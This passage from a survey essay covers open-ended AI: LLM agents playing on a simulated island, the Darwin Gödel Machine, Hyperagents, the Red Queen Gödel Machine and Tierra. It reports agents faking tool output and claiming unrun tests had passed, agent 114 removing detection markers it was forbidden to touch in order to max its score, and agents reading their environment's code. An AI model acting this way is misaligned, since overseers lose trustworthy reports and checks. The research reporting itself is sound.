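| Build as many towers of five cubes as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two; the most was 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the most was 6 |
| Put as many objects as possible on the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a cube onto the Spire quickly without climbing | 3 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest single column | Similar scores, but two agents reached only 4 cubes | Similar scores, and nobody built one that low |

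The island starts with twelve cubes, enough for two towers of five, so any agent that built a third tower had learned to make cubes with the rock. The results are good evidence that the notes were useful, but weaker evidence for play as a way of learning, because no comparison group spent 30 hours on the island under instructions to study its physics or practise building. Agents given those instructions might have learned as much or more.

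The team also erased every mention of one piece of knowledge from an agent's memory files, then ran the edited and unedited versions five times on each goal.

- Agent 2 lost the trick of making cubes with the rock. Its average fell from six towers to two, and its scores on the other goals did not change.
- Agent 1 lost the trick of throwing during a jump. Its time to land a cube on the Spire rose from 60 seconds to 19 minutes. It put more objects on the Spire than before, probably because it went back to the slower but more reliable method of carrying them up.
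- Agent 7 lost a false belief, that cubes do not stack reliably when placed and that towers have to be built by throwing. Its tallest tower became significantly higher.

These edits show that specific sentences in the files caused specific abilities. They cover only three agents, which the researchers selected, and all five repeats test the history of one agent.

Agent 12 shows how much a wrong note can hold an agent back. It recorded as "verified" that a jump lifts the body by about 0.02 units and advised itself not to waste time on climbing, although other agents climbed by jumping throughout their runs. Nothing on the island scored agent 12 for height, so it had no outside signal that the note was wrong.

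The researchers did not know that their simulator allowed the mid-jump throw. Agent 1 threw a cube straight up while jumping and expected it to reach a height of about 26, but it reached 32.24. The agent guessed that the cube had inherited some of its body's upward speed. The cube could also have gone higher just because it was released from higher up, so the agent tested its guess by throwing on the way down. If the guess was right, the cube should end up lower than after a throw from standing. It reached 16.27, compared with 19.55 from standing.

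The simulator's code confirms the guess. For a vertical throw at full strength, the cube's launch speed is

10 + 6 + 0.35 × (the body's vertical speed)

If the body is rising at 10 units per second, the cube leaves at 19.5 instead of 16. It then rises about 50% higher, because height grows with the square of launch speed. Five other Opus agents also worked this out and tested it. The researchers had asked a coding assistant running GPT-5.5 to write the island's program from a general description, and it added the inherited speed without being asked.

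### Taking away the curious character

An agent whose instructions describe it as curious may explore because it is following them. The five Opus runs without SOUL.md address this objection. Cloos and colleagues also cut back their additions to the assistant's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any message. The full version told the agent that it was a being living in its world, gave it a name and encouraged it to do whatever it wanted. The reduced version said only where the agent's files were, that they persist, and how to fetch the list of commands.

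The team saw no clear difference in the range of activities. The runs with other models point the same way, since GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 had the full description of a curious character and did much less. The description was therefore neither necessary for the variety nor enough to produce it, and the choice of model mattered more. (The models also ran in different coding assistants, each with its own default instructions, so the comparison does not isolate the models completely.)

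However, the test removed less than it might seem to, because the memory files stayed and they begin with their own instructions. The knowledge file includes instructions to record what the agent knows and can do, to separate what it has tested from what it suspects, and to write down what would confirm or refute each hypothesis. An agent that reads this before its first step already has a format for recording experiments. That could explain some of the experiments, but probably not the bowling. The other settings also stayed the same, presumably including the automatic message telling the agent to continue.

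The result also depends on five runs and on a measure of range. An agent that did everything half as often could still collect the same labels. The catalogue of play episodes does not include these five runs.

### What else people supplied

The automatic message probably matters more than the curious character. Cloos and colleagues report that the model frequently signals that it has finished and waits for another message, so without the automatic one, many of these 30-hour runs might have ended within the first hour. The agents could choose any activity but could not stop, and some came as close to stopping as they could by answering each prompt with a single full stop. The team labelled those stretches as resting.

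The agent can also get ideas from the objects on the island. A ring can serve as a hoop, and twelve cubes can form a clock face. Because the agent perceives the world only as text, it perceives objects partly through their names, and a column called "Spire" suggests climbing in a way that "object 14" might not. Runs with neutral names would show how much of the climbing depends on the names.

The agents' behavior also depended on whether their environment was sealed. In early runs it was not, and agents read the source code of their world and found other runs. Some inferred from the surrounding folders that they were part of an experiment and began writing notes about what it was testing. After the researchers closed off these routes, the agents' attention stayed on the island.

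The model's training on human text contributes most to what the agents do. Nothing on the island refers to basketball, Orion or Christmas trees, yet agents built or played all three. Cloos and colleagues argue that memorised examples cannot be the whole explanation, because the agents acted in a world they had never seen and acquired knowledge that helped them later. This argument is convincing for techniques such as the mid-jump throw, but it does not explain why the agents found a sailboat worth drawing. The agents learned the physics for themselves, but their sense of what would be fun to do with it is so similar to ours that it probably came from human text.

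The judge has the same bias by design. Its scoring guide for the comparison of Claude models used examples of ordinary human play, such as a person treating a cardboard box as a spacecraft, so an agent absorbed in a pursuit with no human counterpart would score low.

### Other agents left to choose

*What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025) describes an experiment with 18 runs of six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google. The agents ran continuously with no assigned task, a persistent memory and feedback from their own output. Some produced projects that lasted many cycles, some investigated their own thinking, and some developed theories about their own nature. Some models showed the same one of these three patterns in every run.

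Two of those three patterns are introspective, but the island agents mostly were not. This may be partly because the island agents had things to throw, and walls kept them from finding out that they were in an experiment. Szeider also had models assess one another's behaviour and found that each had its own stable biases in how it judged itself and others. That is a reason for caution about the island study, where one Claude model judged the play of others.

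In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) took a more directive approach. Their agent used the small model Qwen3-4B and could list, read and write files. Its instructions encouraged curiosity and directed it to propose a task when the user gave it none, solve that task and store a summary.

The agent solved its own tasks well but chose them poorly. Over many runs it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a palindrome checker and several programs for recognising perfect squares, all standard exercises in the text such models learn from. It did not look around its folder unless instructed to, and then it often got stuck rereading the same files. When it failed to record that it had finished a task, it proposed the same one again. Asking it to store the task, the action and the outcome together gave the most varied results.

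Nachkov and colleagues suggest that nobody has trained these models to invent tasks, and they plan to do so. They hold that there is "no absolute open-endedness", because an agent's goals always depend on how people built and instructed it. They see behaviour that appears unbounded as the realistic aim.

*TerraLingua* (2026), by researchers at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, tested the effect of instructions more directly. Twenty agents start on a 50-by-50 grid where food is scarce, each with 50 units of energy and a lifespan of at most 100 steps. Agents can move, send messages, give or steal energy, spend energy on offspring, and leave notes that others can read and change. All agents run on the same 32-billion-parameter model. The researchers varied the motivational part of the prompt and ran each version five times, for up to 3,000 steps.

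| Instructions | Average survival of the population (steps) | Notes per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Physical rules only | 1,589.8 | 2.33 |
| Rules and minimal guidance | 1,671.4 | 5.31 |
| Rules and encouragement to be creative | 107.8 | 9.62 |

The agents encouraged to be creative wrote notes, hardly looked for food and almost never reproduced, so their populations lasted little longer than a single lifetime. They wrote more notes per agent than those given minimal guidance, but the notes were no more original. A Claude model rated each note's novelty from 0 to 5 by comparing it with earlier ones, and 0.4% of notes scored above 3 in both groups.

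In *TerraLingua*, removing the guidance altogether cut the notes per agent by more than half. In the island study, removing the curious character made no clear difference. Both results can be right, because the island study used a much stronger model and counted kinds of activity, while *TerraLingua* counted output. Island agents without SOUL.md also kept the memory instructions.

In all four experiments, a language model running in a loop, with somewhere to store notes, stayed active without an assigned task. What people put into the system also shaped what it did in all four. In the two studies that compared models from several companies, the models' behavior differed more than one would expect if the environment alone determined it. In the other two, the wording of the instructions had large effects, and Nachkov's agent depended heavily on which notes it saved. Stronger models seem to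 need less prompting, but the four studies differ in too many other ways to establish this.

### Whether the motivation is intrinsic

Agents that receive no reward during a run have no intrinsic reward in the technical sense. The dispute is about whether they have intrinsic motivation in the older, psychological sense of doing something because it is interesting or enjoyable in itself.

Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, argue that language-model agents lack intrinsic motivation. In these agents, a program repeatedly assembles a prompt from the instructions, the latest observation and a summary of earlier steps, the model predicts a likely continuation, and the program carries out any action it contains. The agent can choose its next action but cannot decline to respond. Franceschelli and Musolesi conclude that such agents "work only on external inputs".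 They add that intrinsically motivated action must be voluntary and experienced as one's own, which they link to consciousness, and they think current systems lack consciousness.

They are just as critical of the curiosity rewards used in reinforcement learning, which they call an "approximate, synthetic version" of intrinsic motivation. Their idea of intrinsic motivation includes choosing a task, or redefining it, to make it more enjoyable.

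Cloos and colleagues claim that Eko's activities have the observable features by which scholars recognise play in people and animals, including the pursuit of goals that serve no further purpose. They leave open whether Eko enjoys anything and do not claim to know which mechanisms inside the model produce the activities. A good example is Agent 10's juggling, in which it cancelled its own record, set a stricter standard and started again, although no one would have checked the record and the agent gained nothing by doing so. A sceptic could reply that developers train coding assistants to check their results, and that the agent was applying this habit to a game.

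The sceptics' strongest point is that the agents often stopped when left alone and started again because an automatic message prompted them. But the message did not suggest juggling or bowling. The model chose those activities, based on preferences it acquired in training. Whether that makes the choice the agent's own depends partly on definition, since people also acquire their tastes from upbringing and culture. If the definition includes conscious enjoyment, records of behaviour cannot settle the question.

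Franceschelli and Musolesi also object that experience leaves no trace on the model, which processes any new information with the same fixed weights. The memory edits show that the agent as a whole, model and files together, did learn from its experience, since deleting a few sentences removed an ability. The model itself did not change, so whether the objection holds depends on whether "the agent" means the model alone or the model with its files.

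Franceschelli and Musolesi warn that an agent with authentic intrinsic motivation could pursue useless activities and escape human control. Cloos and colleagues note that self-directed play can conflict with following instructions, so they want it confined to monitored, simulated worlds. They nevertheless suggest strengthening the tendency to play in the models themselves, possibly with curiosity rewards. Researchers would then again have to choose a formula for what an agent should find interesting, this time during training.

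## AI-generating algorithms and self-modifying coding agents

The language-model agents left alone on an island changed only their notes. People had designed the model, the algorithm that trained it and the program that ran it. In *AI-GAs* (2019), Jeff Clune, a computer scientist then at Uber AI Labs and a co-author of POET, proposed automating that work too. An AI-generating algorithm would start from something simple and learn by itself how to produce general AI, by which he means roughly AI at least as smart as people.

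### Learning the parts instead of designing them

In Clune's account, most researchers follow a "manual path", looking for the building blocks of intelligence that somebody will later have to combine. His admittedly partial list has more than fifty blocks, including curiosity rewards. The most ambitious combinations he knew of joined between six and thirteen, and he thinks joining dozens or hundreds might take an effort like the Apollo programme. His alternative is to learn the blocks, and it has three pillars.

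- **Architectures.** A search tries out designs for neural networks and keeps those that learn best. By 2019, such searches had found image classifiers that beat the best hand-designed ones on two standard tests.
- **Learning algorithms.** An outer training process produces a network that is good at learning. One method finds starting weights from which a few adjustments solve any task of a given kind. Another trains a network with internal memory, so that its changing activity does the learning while its weights stay fixed.
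- **Environments.** The algorithm generates its own training worlds, including their reward functions, in an order that suits the learner.

Clune considers the environments the least studied pillar and probably the hardest. He knew of no attempt to combine all three.

One of Clune's two arguments comes from the history of machine learning and resembles Sutton's bitter lesson, which he cites. In computer vision, programmers first wrote whole recognition systems by hand. They then wrote only the features, such as edge detectors, and let a learning algorithm combine them. From about 2012 they trained the entire system on data, which worked better and adapted more easily to new problems. Clune expects the learning algorithms themselves to be learned in the same way.

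This history is good evidence for learning architectures and algorithms. It provides much less evidence about environments, because people still set the task at every stage, as they did in Sutton's examples.

The other argument is that evolution has already produced intelligence once. A "remarkably unintelligent algorithm", in Clune's words, began with simple replicators and ended with the human mind, so he calls this the only approach that is certain to be able to work. Evolution's success doesn't show that researchers have enough computation to repeat it. Clune acknowledges that evolution used unfathomable amounts of computation, but he is betting that researchers can extract the principles and skip most of it. A single success also doesn't show how likely intelligence is to emerge under the right conditions, which Clune lists among the questions that an AI-generating algorithm might one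 day answer.

He thinks this path is more likely than the manual one to reach general AI first, though he is very uncertain, and he argues that even a 1% to 5% chance would justify a matching share of research effort. He also distinguishes producing general AI from open-endedness. An AI-generating algorithm set to pass the Turing test would stop when it succeeded, while a program that composed original music forever would be open-ended but never produce general AI.

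### What would make an environment good

A program that generates environments needs its own reward. Clune thinks it is unrealistic to reward it for making learners more intelligent, partly because nobody agrees on how to measure intelligence. In an example he borrows from Stanley and Lehman, somebody tries to breed intelligence from bacteria by selecting those with the best IQ scores. Every bacterium fails, so the scores can't guide selection until something with roughly a child's mind exists. Where the scores do vary, they are likely to be deceptive. He therefore recommends aiming at a chosen task only when the learner is already close to solving it.

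For ambitious goals, Clune prefers to generate an ever larger collection of challenges, as POET does. POET could decide which obstacle courses to keep because its designers had written a reward for walking and a range of acceptable scores. Clune writes that he has no answer for how to choose environments without such a reward. His most promising idea is to count an environment as useful if agents from earlier environments learn it faster than beginners do but still have something to learn.

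Suppose beginners need 1,000 rounds of training to master a new world. If experienced agents need 200, the world passes. It fails if they also need 1,000, because nothing they learned before was relevant, or if they succeed immediately, because they have nothing to learn from it. Clune hopes that the comparison with beginners would exclude challenges that are hard in arbitrary ways. It may not exclude dull ones, since an agent that had memorised one telephone directory would probably learn the next one faster.

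Clune leaves open how to limit a generator to environments that people find interesting, or that lead to an intelligence useful in our world. OMNI, which he co-wrote four years later, used a language model to judge what people would find interesting.

The generator also needs a way to describe environments. POET's list of obstacle sizes could not express a door, a swimming pool or a game of chess. Clune calls an encoding "Darwin Complete" if it can express any possible learning environment. The name echoes "Turing-complete", the term for a system that can carry out any computation. His group's candidate is the Generative Teaching Network, a neural network that produces training data for a second network. Some neural networks are Turing-complete in theory, so a Generative Teaching Network could in principle produce anything from labelled pictures to a virtual world with sound and touch.

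In the first experiments, the student learned to recognise handwritten digits. The researchers tested the student on real digits, traced its errors back through its whole training and adjusted the teacher to reduce them. The student learned four times as fast from the teacher's images as from real ones, although the teacher's images were unrecognisable to people. A person had still chosen the task, an approach that Clune himself considers unsuitable for ambitious goals.

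Being able to express every environment also doesn't help a search find the good ones. Clune concedes that the space may be too large and suggests restricting it to a physics simulator with laws like ours. That would make the resulting skills more relevant, but the designer would again be specifying the world. He also expects researchers to supply the type of neural network, a population of agents, separate niches for them and a way for agents to move between niches. They might also let the generator use the internet to borrow problems from textbooks and skills from videos. He claims only that this list will be shorter than the manual path's.

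### An agent that rewrites its own program

The nearest working system automates a smaller part of this programme. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had coding agents rewrite their own software. The system is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change is beneficial. In practice, nearly no real change can be proved beneficial, so the Darwin Gödel Machine makes the change and tests the result. Jenny Zhang had also led the work on OMNI, and Clune was a senior member of both teams.

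Each agent is a Python program wrapped around a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the main experiment, whose weights never change. The first agent has two tools. One runs commands, and the other displays or overwrites whole files. The system then runs for 80 rounds, each of which produces one new agent:

1. **Parent.** The system samples an agent from the archive.
2. **Diagnosis.** A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task the parent failed and writes a request for one general improvement.
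3. **Rewriting.** The parent carries out the request on a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. **Test.** The child attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it gets 50 more, and on the main benchmark the strongest agents get another 140.
5. **Archive.** Any child that still runs and can edit code joins the archive, however low its score.

The archive rule is a minimal criterion. The preference for good agents comes in when the system samples parents, with a weight of

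1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

where α is the share of tasks an agent solves and n is the number of its working children. An agent that solves half the tasks and has four children gets 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. One that solves 30% and has no children gets about 0.12, so it is slightly more likely to be chosen. Zhang and colleagues call the second factor a novelty bonus, but it counts offspring and does not compare behaviour. An agent that works just like twenty others receives the full bonus as long as nobody has branched from it.

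The researchers used two benchmarks. SWE-bench consists of real problem reports from open-source software projects and uses hidden tests to check each solution. Polyglot contains shorter exercises in several programming languages.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system, best agent | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| No self-modification (the starting agent writes every change) | 39.0% | 28.0% |
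| Always branching from the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive (always rewriting the latest agent) | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The best agent came close to OpenHands, a leading open-source agent designed by people, which solved 51.0% of the same SWE-bench tasks. Its improvements included a tool for viewing part of a file, a tool for replacing an exact piece of text, and a check that made it try again if it had changed only the test files. Later agents also produced several solutions and had a model choose the best.

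The archive contributed more than the self-modification. The system gained 30 points on SWE-bench with both and 19 with only the archive. With only self-modification it gained three, because one bad rewrite damaged every later agent. Two of the best agent's ancestors, at rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. A search that branched only from the current best agent would have abandoned this lineage at those points, as objective-based search abandoned the right corridor in the maze.

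Comparing the full system with the versions that lack the archive or self-modification is not quite fair, because a full run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000 and took two weeks, while a run of either reduced version cost about $10,000. Zhang and colleagues ran the full system three times on Polyglot, with a mean of 40.7% and a standard deviation of 2.3 points, but report no repeated runs on SWE-bench. Some of the gain is also specific to the tasks used for selection. The best Polyglot agent solved 38.0% of those tasks and 30.7% of the full benchmark.

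The improvements often carried over to other settings. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot tasks, about twice the starting agent's 14.2%. When run with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks, against 19.0% for the starting agent with the same model. The agent that evolved on Polyglot transferred less well. Replacing its model with either of two Claude models left it only about one point ahead of the starting agent.

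### The benchmark and the agent that gamed its score

People wrote everything that determines which agents do well. Users reported the problems, programmers wrote the hidden tests, and reviewers filtered SWE-bench to remove tasks they thought unsolvable. All 200 tasks in this experiment came from the Python projects Django, Sphinx and Astropy. The agents do not choose problems and cannot edit the rules for sampling parents or keeping the archive. The system therefore covers part of the learner's design but leaves out generated environments, another of Clune's pillars.

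This line of work also relies less on SWE-bench now. Zhang and colleagues thought its tasks were probably in the models' training data, in which case a high score partly reflects memorization. Two 2026 successors, Hyperagents and the Red Queen Gödel Machine, evolve their coding agents on Polyglot or on a newer benchmark, DeepSWE.

In a separate experiment, agents that could reach the instruments measuring them sometimes wrote out a command and its result as text without running anything. In one log, an agent reported that all six tests had passed, though it had run none. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by Sakana AI, which collaborated on the system, reports that such logs became part of the agent's own record, so it later treated its changes as having passed.

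The researchers set the system to stop its agents from imitating tool calls and inventing the results. Whenever an agent really used a tool, its program added special markers to the log, so markers in the model's own text showed that the model was imitating a tool call. Each agent's score was an average over three tasks, with a maximum of 2. Agent 96 reached 1.67 without evading the check, after its ancestors had tried measures such as deleting invented results from the text. Agent 114 reached 2.0 after only two modifications, by removing the markers, which its instructions forbade. It still invented results, but the checker could no longer detect them.

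Zhang and colleagues hid the checking code from the agents and report that this kind of cheating was more frequent when they did not. An agent could still cheat by editing the markers, which were in its own program. The researchers had to inspect the archive to catch the cheat, but this was easy because the archive records every change.

### Making the improver editable

The Darwin Gödel Machine depends on the fact that rewriting an agent is a programming task. An agent that gets better at programming should therefore also get better at rewriting itself, but an agent that evolved to write better poems would not have this advantage. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) try to remove this dependence. A hyperagent is a single program with two parts, a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that edits the program. The meta agent can also edit itself, which replaces the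 Darwin Gödel Machine's fixed step where o1 suggested improvements.

The team ran the system on four kinds of task, five times each. On Polyglot it did about as well as its predecessor. Its median scores on held-out problems from two of the tasks are below.

| System | Predicting whether a conference accepted a paper | Writing a reward function for a robot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
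| Darwin Gödel Machine, unchanged | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand to each task | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents without an editable meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The starting agent's score of zero on paper review exaggerates the progress. Its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the improvement was learning how to submit one. The lead over the version adapted by hand was not statistically significant, but the result is still useful because the system did without the engineering that a person had supplied for each task. The robot task also tested transfer. Agents evolved by writing rewards for walking, then had to write one that raised the robot's body as high as possible. Hyperagents nearly always produced a robot that jumped, while the hand-adapted system often produced one that only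 stood tall.

The strongest evidence that the meta agent itself improved comes from grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. In 50 rounds, the original meta agent failed to produce a better grader (a median gain of 0.0), but meta agents that had evolved on paper review and robot reward design succeeded. Zhang and colleagues attribute nearly all of the benefit to the meta agent rather than to the task agent that came with it. The evolved meta agents had developed features that are useful for almost any task, including a persistent memory and a record of how earlier versions had performed.

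The system again relies on fixed tests to guide it in a useful direction. It uses recorded acceptance decisions for the papers, expert grades for the mathematics, a simulator's measurements for the robots and automatic tests for the code. A hand-written rule still samples the parents in the main experiments. Zhang and colleagues say that their results do not establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

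### Letting the evaluator evolve

A fixed test eventually stops distinguishing between good agents. Alex Iacob says, "The test does not merely measure progress, it defines it", in *The Red Queen hypothesis*, a 2026 University of Cambridge article about his team's attempt to solve this problem. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) evolve agents together with their evaluators. The name comes from a hypothesis in biology that species must keep adapting because their competitors do.

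The system extends Hyperagents with the search method of the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) lists among the successors to the Darwin Gödel Machine. That method chooses parents by the combined record of each agent and all its descendants, because an agent's own score is a poor predictor of what its descendants can achieve. For example, an agent that solved 3 of 10 tasks and whose two children solved 6 and 7 of 10 scores 16 out of 30, or 0.53.

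If the evaluator changes during the search, scores from before and after the change can't be compared, because one evaluator may be stricter than the other. To avoid this, Iacob and colleagues divide the search into epochs. Within an epoch, one frozen evaluator judges all the agents' work, while challengers try to beat it on the anchor, a fixed set of examples with known answers. At the end of the epoch, the best performer on the anchor takes over, and the system erases every score that depended on the old evaluator.

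| What the agents produce | Evaluator that evolves | Anchor for the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | Reviewer | Recorded decisions to accept or reject papers |
| Mathematical proofs | Grader | Grades that people gave to Olympiad solutions |
| Code | Code reviewer | Accepted and rejected changes to software |

To limit the influence of luck, the system ranks candidates by a cautious estimate, the 5th percentile of the plausible values for their true success rate. An evaluator that got its only example right would receive 0.22, and one that got ten out of ten right would receive 0.76. If no estimate is off by more than η, a new evaluator's true score on the anchor is provably at most 2η below the old one's. For example, if errors are at most 0.03, the score can drop by at most 0.06. The guarantee applies only to the anchor, so it does not show that an evaluator judges well on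 work unlike those examples.

Programs can be tested by running them, so for code the evolving reviewer was an additional signal. On DeepSWE, the system's best coder solved 82.1% of held-out tasks using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at a low reasoning setting, against 75.0% for the same kind of search with frozen evaluation. The evolved coders' reported scores are all multiples of 1/28, so the held-out set may be small and the lead may come from a few tasks. On Polyglot the difference was smaller, 71.7% against 69.9%, though the system also used fewer tokens.

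Papers and proofs have no automatic test, so the evolving evaluator was the only source of feedback on them. Evolved writers raised their acceptance rate from 21.8% to 40.5% with a panel of AI judges. This result is hard to interpret because the writers evolved to get approval from one AI reviewer and may have learned how to get it from others.

Iacob and colleagues addressed a related bias, that AI reviewers tend to favour AI-written work. Each time their method replaced a reviewer, it collected the AI-written papers that reviewer had accepted and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The final reviewer was equally strict with AI-written and human-written papers. The method treats all the collected papers as deserving rejection, although nobody had read them to check.

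The anchor therefore limits how far the standard can move. People no longer write the evaluator, but their past judgements determine which evaluator takes over, much as OMNI's measure of what is interesting comes from what people have written. Iacob and colleagues expect these judgements to limit how good an evaluator can become, so they added pressure to reject machine-written papers. According to the University of Cambridge article, the work is preliminary, and longer searches will be needed to show how far the method can scale.

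### Systems that choose their own direction

Clune considers his own proposal more dangerous than the manual path. An AI-generating algorithm might make little visible progress until somebody adds the last missing ingredient, so its designer might learn only afterwards that it had worked. The designer would also have less control over the values of what it produced. If researchers copied nature's competition because it was the fastest route, they might breed deception and violence along with intelligence, and perhaps create agents that suffer. Clune published the idea because he reasoned that society would probably pursue it anyway and should prepare. Zhang and colleagues raise a more immediate concern, that if a benchmark omits safety, each generation of self-modification could amplify the omission. They confined their agents to isolated environments with time limits and kept a record of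 every change. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a book on such systems, notes the paradox that the more open-ended the process is, the harder it becomes to keep it improving and stop it from degenerating. Agent 114 is a small example of both concerns, since it got the best possible score without fixing the problem.

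## Digital evolution with survival as the only criterion

Human-made benchmarks and past human judgements still determine which self-modifying coding agents survive. In digital evolution, programs copy themselves inside a computer's memory with occasional errors, and in the purest versions nobody scores them. Programs that leave more copies become more common, which is roughly what fitness means in nature. If survival alone could drive a search indefinitely, a designer would not need to supply a measure or a judge of the programs.

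### Tierra, a world of self-copying programs

The ecologist Thomas Ray built the best-known world of this kind, Tierra. Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, describes starting it with a single program of 80 instructions, which he wrote by hand and which could do nothing except copy itself. He calls such programs creatures. They occupy a block of memory with room for 60,000 instructions, and each has its own simulated processor. The first creature reproduces in four steps:

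1. It searches memory for the patterns of instructions that mark its beginning and its end.
2. It subtracts one address from the other to find its length, and reserves a free block of that size.
3. It runs its copy procedure, which copies the 80 instructions one at a time.
4. It divides, and the copy receives a processor of its own.

The first copy takes 839 executed instructions, and later ones take 813. After about 400,000 instructions, some 375 creatures have filled the memory to 80%, and a component called the reaper begins to remove them. Newborn creatures join the bottom of a queue, and the reaper removes whichever is at the top. A creature that makes an error generally moves up a place, so faulty programs tend to die sooner. The system also causes mutations by flipping random bits, roughly one for every 10,000 instructions executed and one for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied.

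### Parasites and what followed them

A Tierran creature can write only in its own memory, but it can read and run any creature's code. This matters when a mutation flips one bit in the pattern 1100, which marks the first creature's copy procedure. The pattern becomes 1110, the creature's end marker, in the middle of the program. The creature then measures its length as 45 and copies only its first 45 instructions, leaving out the copy procedure.

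The offspring has no copy procedure, so it cannot reproduce alone. But when it searches for the missing pattern, it may find and run a neighbour's copy procedure. It is then a parasite, and it spreads quickly because it has little to copy. If parasites crowd out their hosts, most parasites end up too far from a working copy procedure. Their searches fail, the errors push them up the reaper's queue, and the hosts recover.

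Other strategies evolved in response, none of them written by Ray.

| Length | Strategy |
|---|---|
| 79 | Resists the 45-instruction parasite |
| 51 | Parasite that can live alongside a resistant host |
| 80 | Takes over a parasite's processor, which then copies the host instead |
| 61 | Reproduces only next to others of its kind, which pass its processor along |
| 27 | Sits between two of these cooperators and captures the processor as it passes |

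Parasites also preserved variety. Ray put 20 sizes of host together with mutation turned off, and only the eight smallest remained after 30 million instructions. When he repeated the test with one parasite added, 16 sizes, including the parasite, remained after 35 million. He concluded that much of Tierra's evolution consisted of creatures finding ways to exploit one another, and that in this sense they had invented their own fitness functions.

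### The stagnation

Ray's longest runs, of up to 2.86 billion instructions, gave each program processor time in proportion to its length, so neither short nor long programs had a built-in advantage. Programs 80-odd instructions long dominated for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions. Programs of 400 to 800 instructions then took over within one or two million more. Ray never saw those communities settle at a substantially larger size. Two of them died out soon after their dominant programs grew longer still, probably because of copying errors. At one error per 1,000 instructions copied, about 8% of copies of an 80-instruction program contain an error, compared with 55% for an 800-instruction program.

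Length is a poor guide to complexity, since a long program may be mostly filler. Standish, in *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, estimated how many of a creature's instructions matter. If ω programs of length ℓ behave identically, the complexity is

C = ℓ − log₃₂ ω

because Tierra has 32 instructions. A program of 80 instructions with 32²⁰ equivalents has a complexity of 60. Standish decided which programs were equivalent by having them interact in pairs, which left 26 distinct kinds from a run of 6 billion instructions. Five of them show the pattern.

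| Appeared after (million instructions) | Length | Estimated complexity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Ray's first creature) | 80 | 70.0 |
| 2 (first parasite) | 45 | 36.8 |
| 258 | 139 | 62.9 |
| 3,321 | 397 | 34.3 |
| 5,104 | 38 | 26.2 |

Creatures grew to as many as 526 instructions, but Standish found no sign of increasing complexity. He cautions that the run was not especially long and that a different definition of behaviour would change the values. *Self-Organizing Intelligent Matter* (2021) nevertheless repeats the usual view that Tierra's evolution "eventually peters out".

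### What Ray built in

Ray told the University of Delaware's Messenger that "nothing else was predefined except for the physics and chemistry of the universe" his creatures inhabit, but that physics and chemistry included many of his own design choices. In ordinary machine code almost any mutation breaks the program, so Ray designed a language that could tolerate errors. Its instructions contain no numbers, which keeps the set to 32. They find their targets by matching patterns, an idea he took from the way molecules with complementary shapes bind. Parasites depend on this pattern matching and on his decision to let creatures run one another's code.

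The reaper is a filter in the sense of the five points of human input, and it penalises programs that make errors. The rule for sharing processor time matters even more. When Ray gave every program the same amount, small parasites flourished. When he favoured long programs, one run evolved programs of more than 23,000 instructions. He wrote no score for them to maximise, but his choice of rule determined which sizes did well.

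### Avida and Chromaria

Avida, a descendant of Tierra introduced by Charles Ofria, Chris Adami and Titus Brown, keeps the self-copying programs but usually adds tasks. Organisms that perform logical operations on numbers get extra processor time. *Some Techniques for the Measurement of Complexity in Tierra* explains that Avida's organisms do not interact directly, so experimenters have to impose a task to keep evolution from stagnating.

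Richard Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used this arrangement in a 2003 experiment on how complex features evolve. They rewarded nine operations, multiplying an organism's processor speed by 2 for the easiest and by 32 for the hardest. The hardest operation compares two numbers bit by bit and marks where they agree. It evolved in 23 of 50 populations of 3,600 organisms each, but in none of 50 populations when it was the only operation rewarded. Avida can therefore produce complexity that Tierra did not, but people chose the intermediate rewards, much as they do with staged rewards in reinforcement learning.

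Lisa Soros and Kenneth Stanley wanted new opportunities to come from the organisms themselves. In 2014 they proposed four conditions that an open-ended evolutionary system has to meet, which Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017), in *Open-endedness*, restate:

- Individuals must meet a nontrivial minimal criterion before they reproduce.
- New individuals must create new ways of meeting it.
- Individuals must decide for themselves how and where to interact with the world.
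- Nothing may limit, in principle, how large and complex they can become.

Trees and giraffes illustrate the second condition. Trees were one way to survive, and once they existed, feeding from their tops became another.

Soros and Stanley built Chromaria to test the conditions. Its creatures have coloured bodies, and to reproduce they must travel to a place whose colours match their own closely enough and take root there. Each rooted body becomes part of the landscape, so later creatures can match colours that did not exist before. Survival depends on where a creature settles, and a closer match than required earns no extra reward. The designers still chose colour matching as the task every creature must solve. The conditions are also only conjectured to be necessary, so a world that met all four might still stagnate. Stanley has since loosened the third.

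### Replicators nobody wrote

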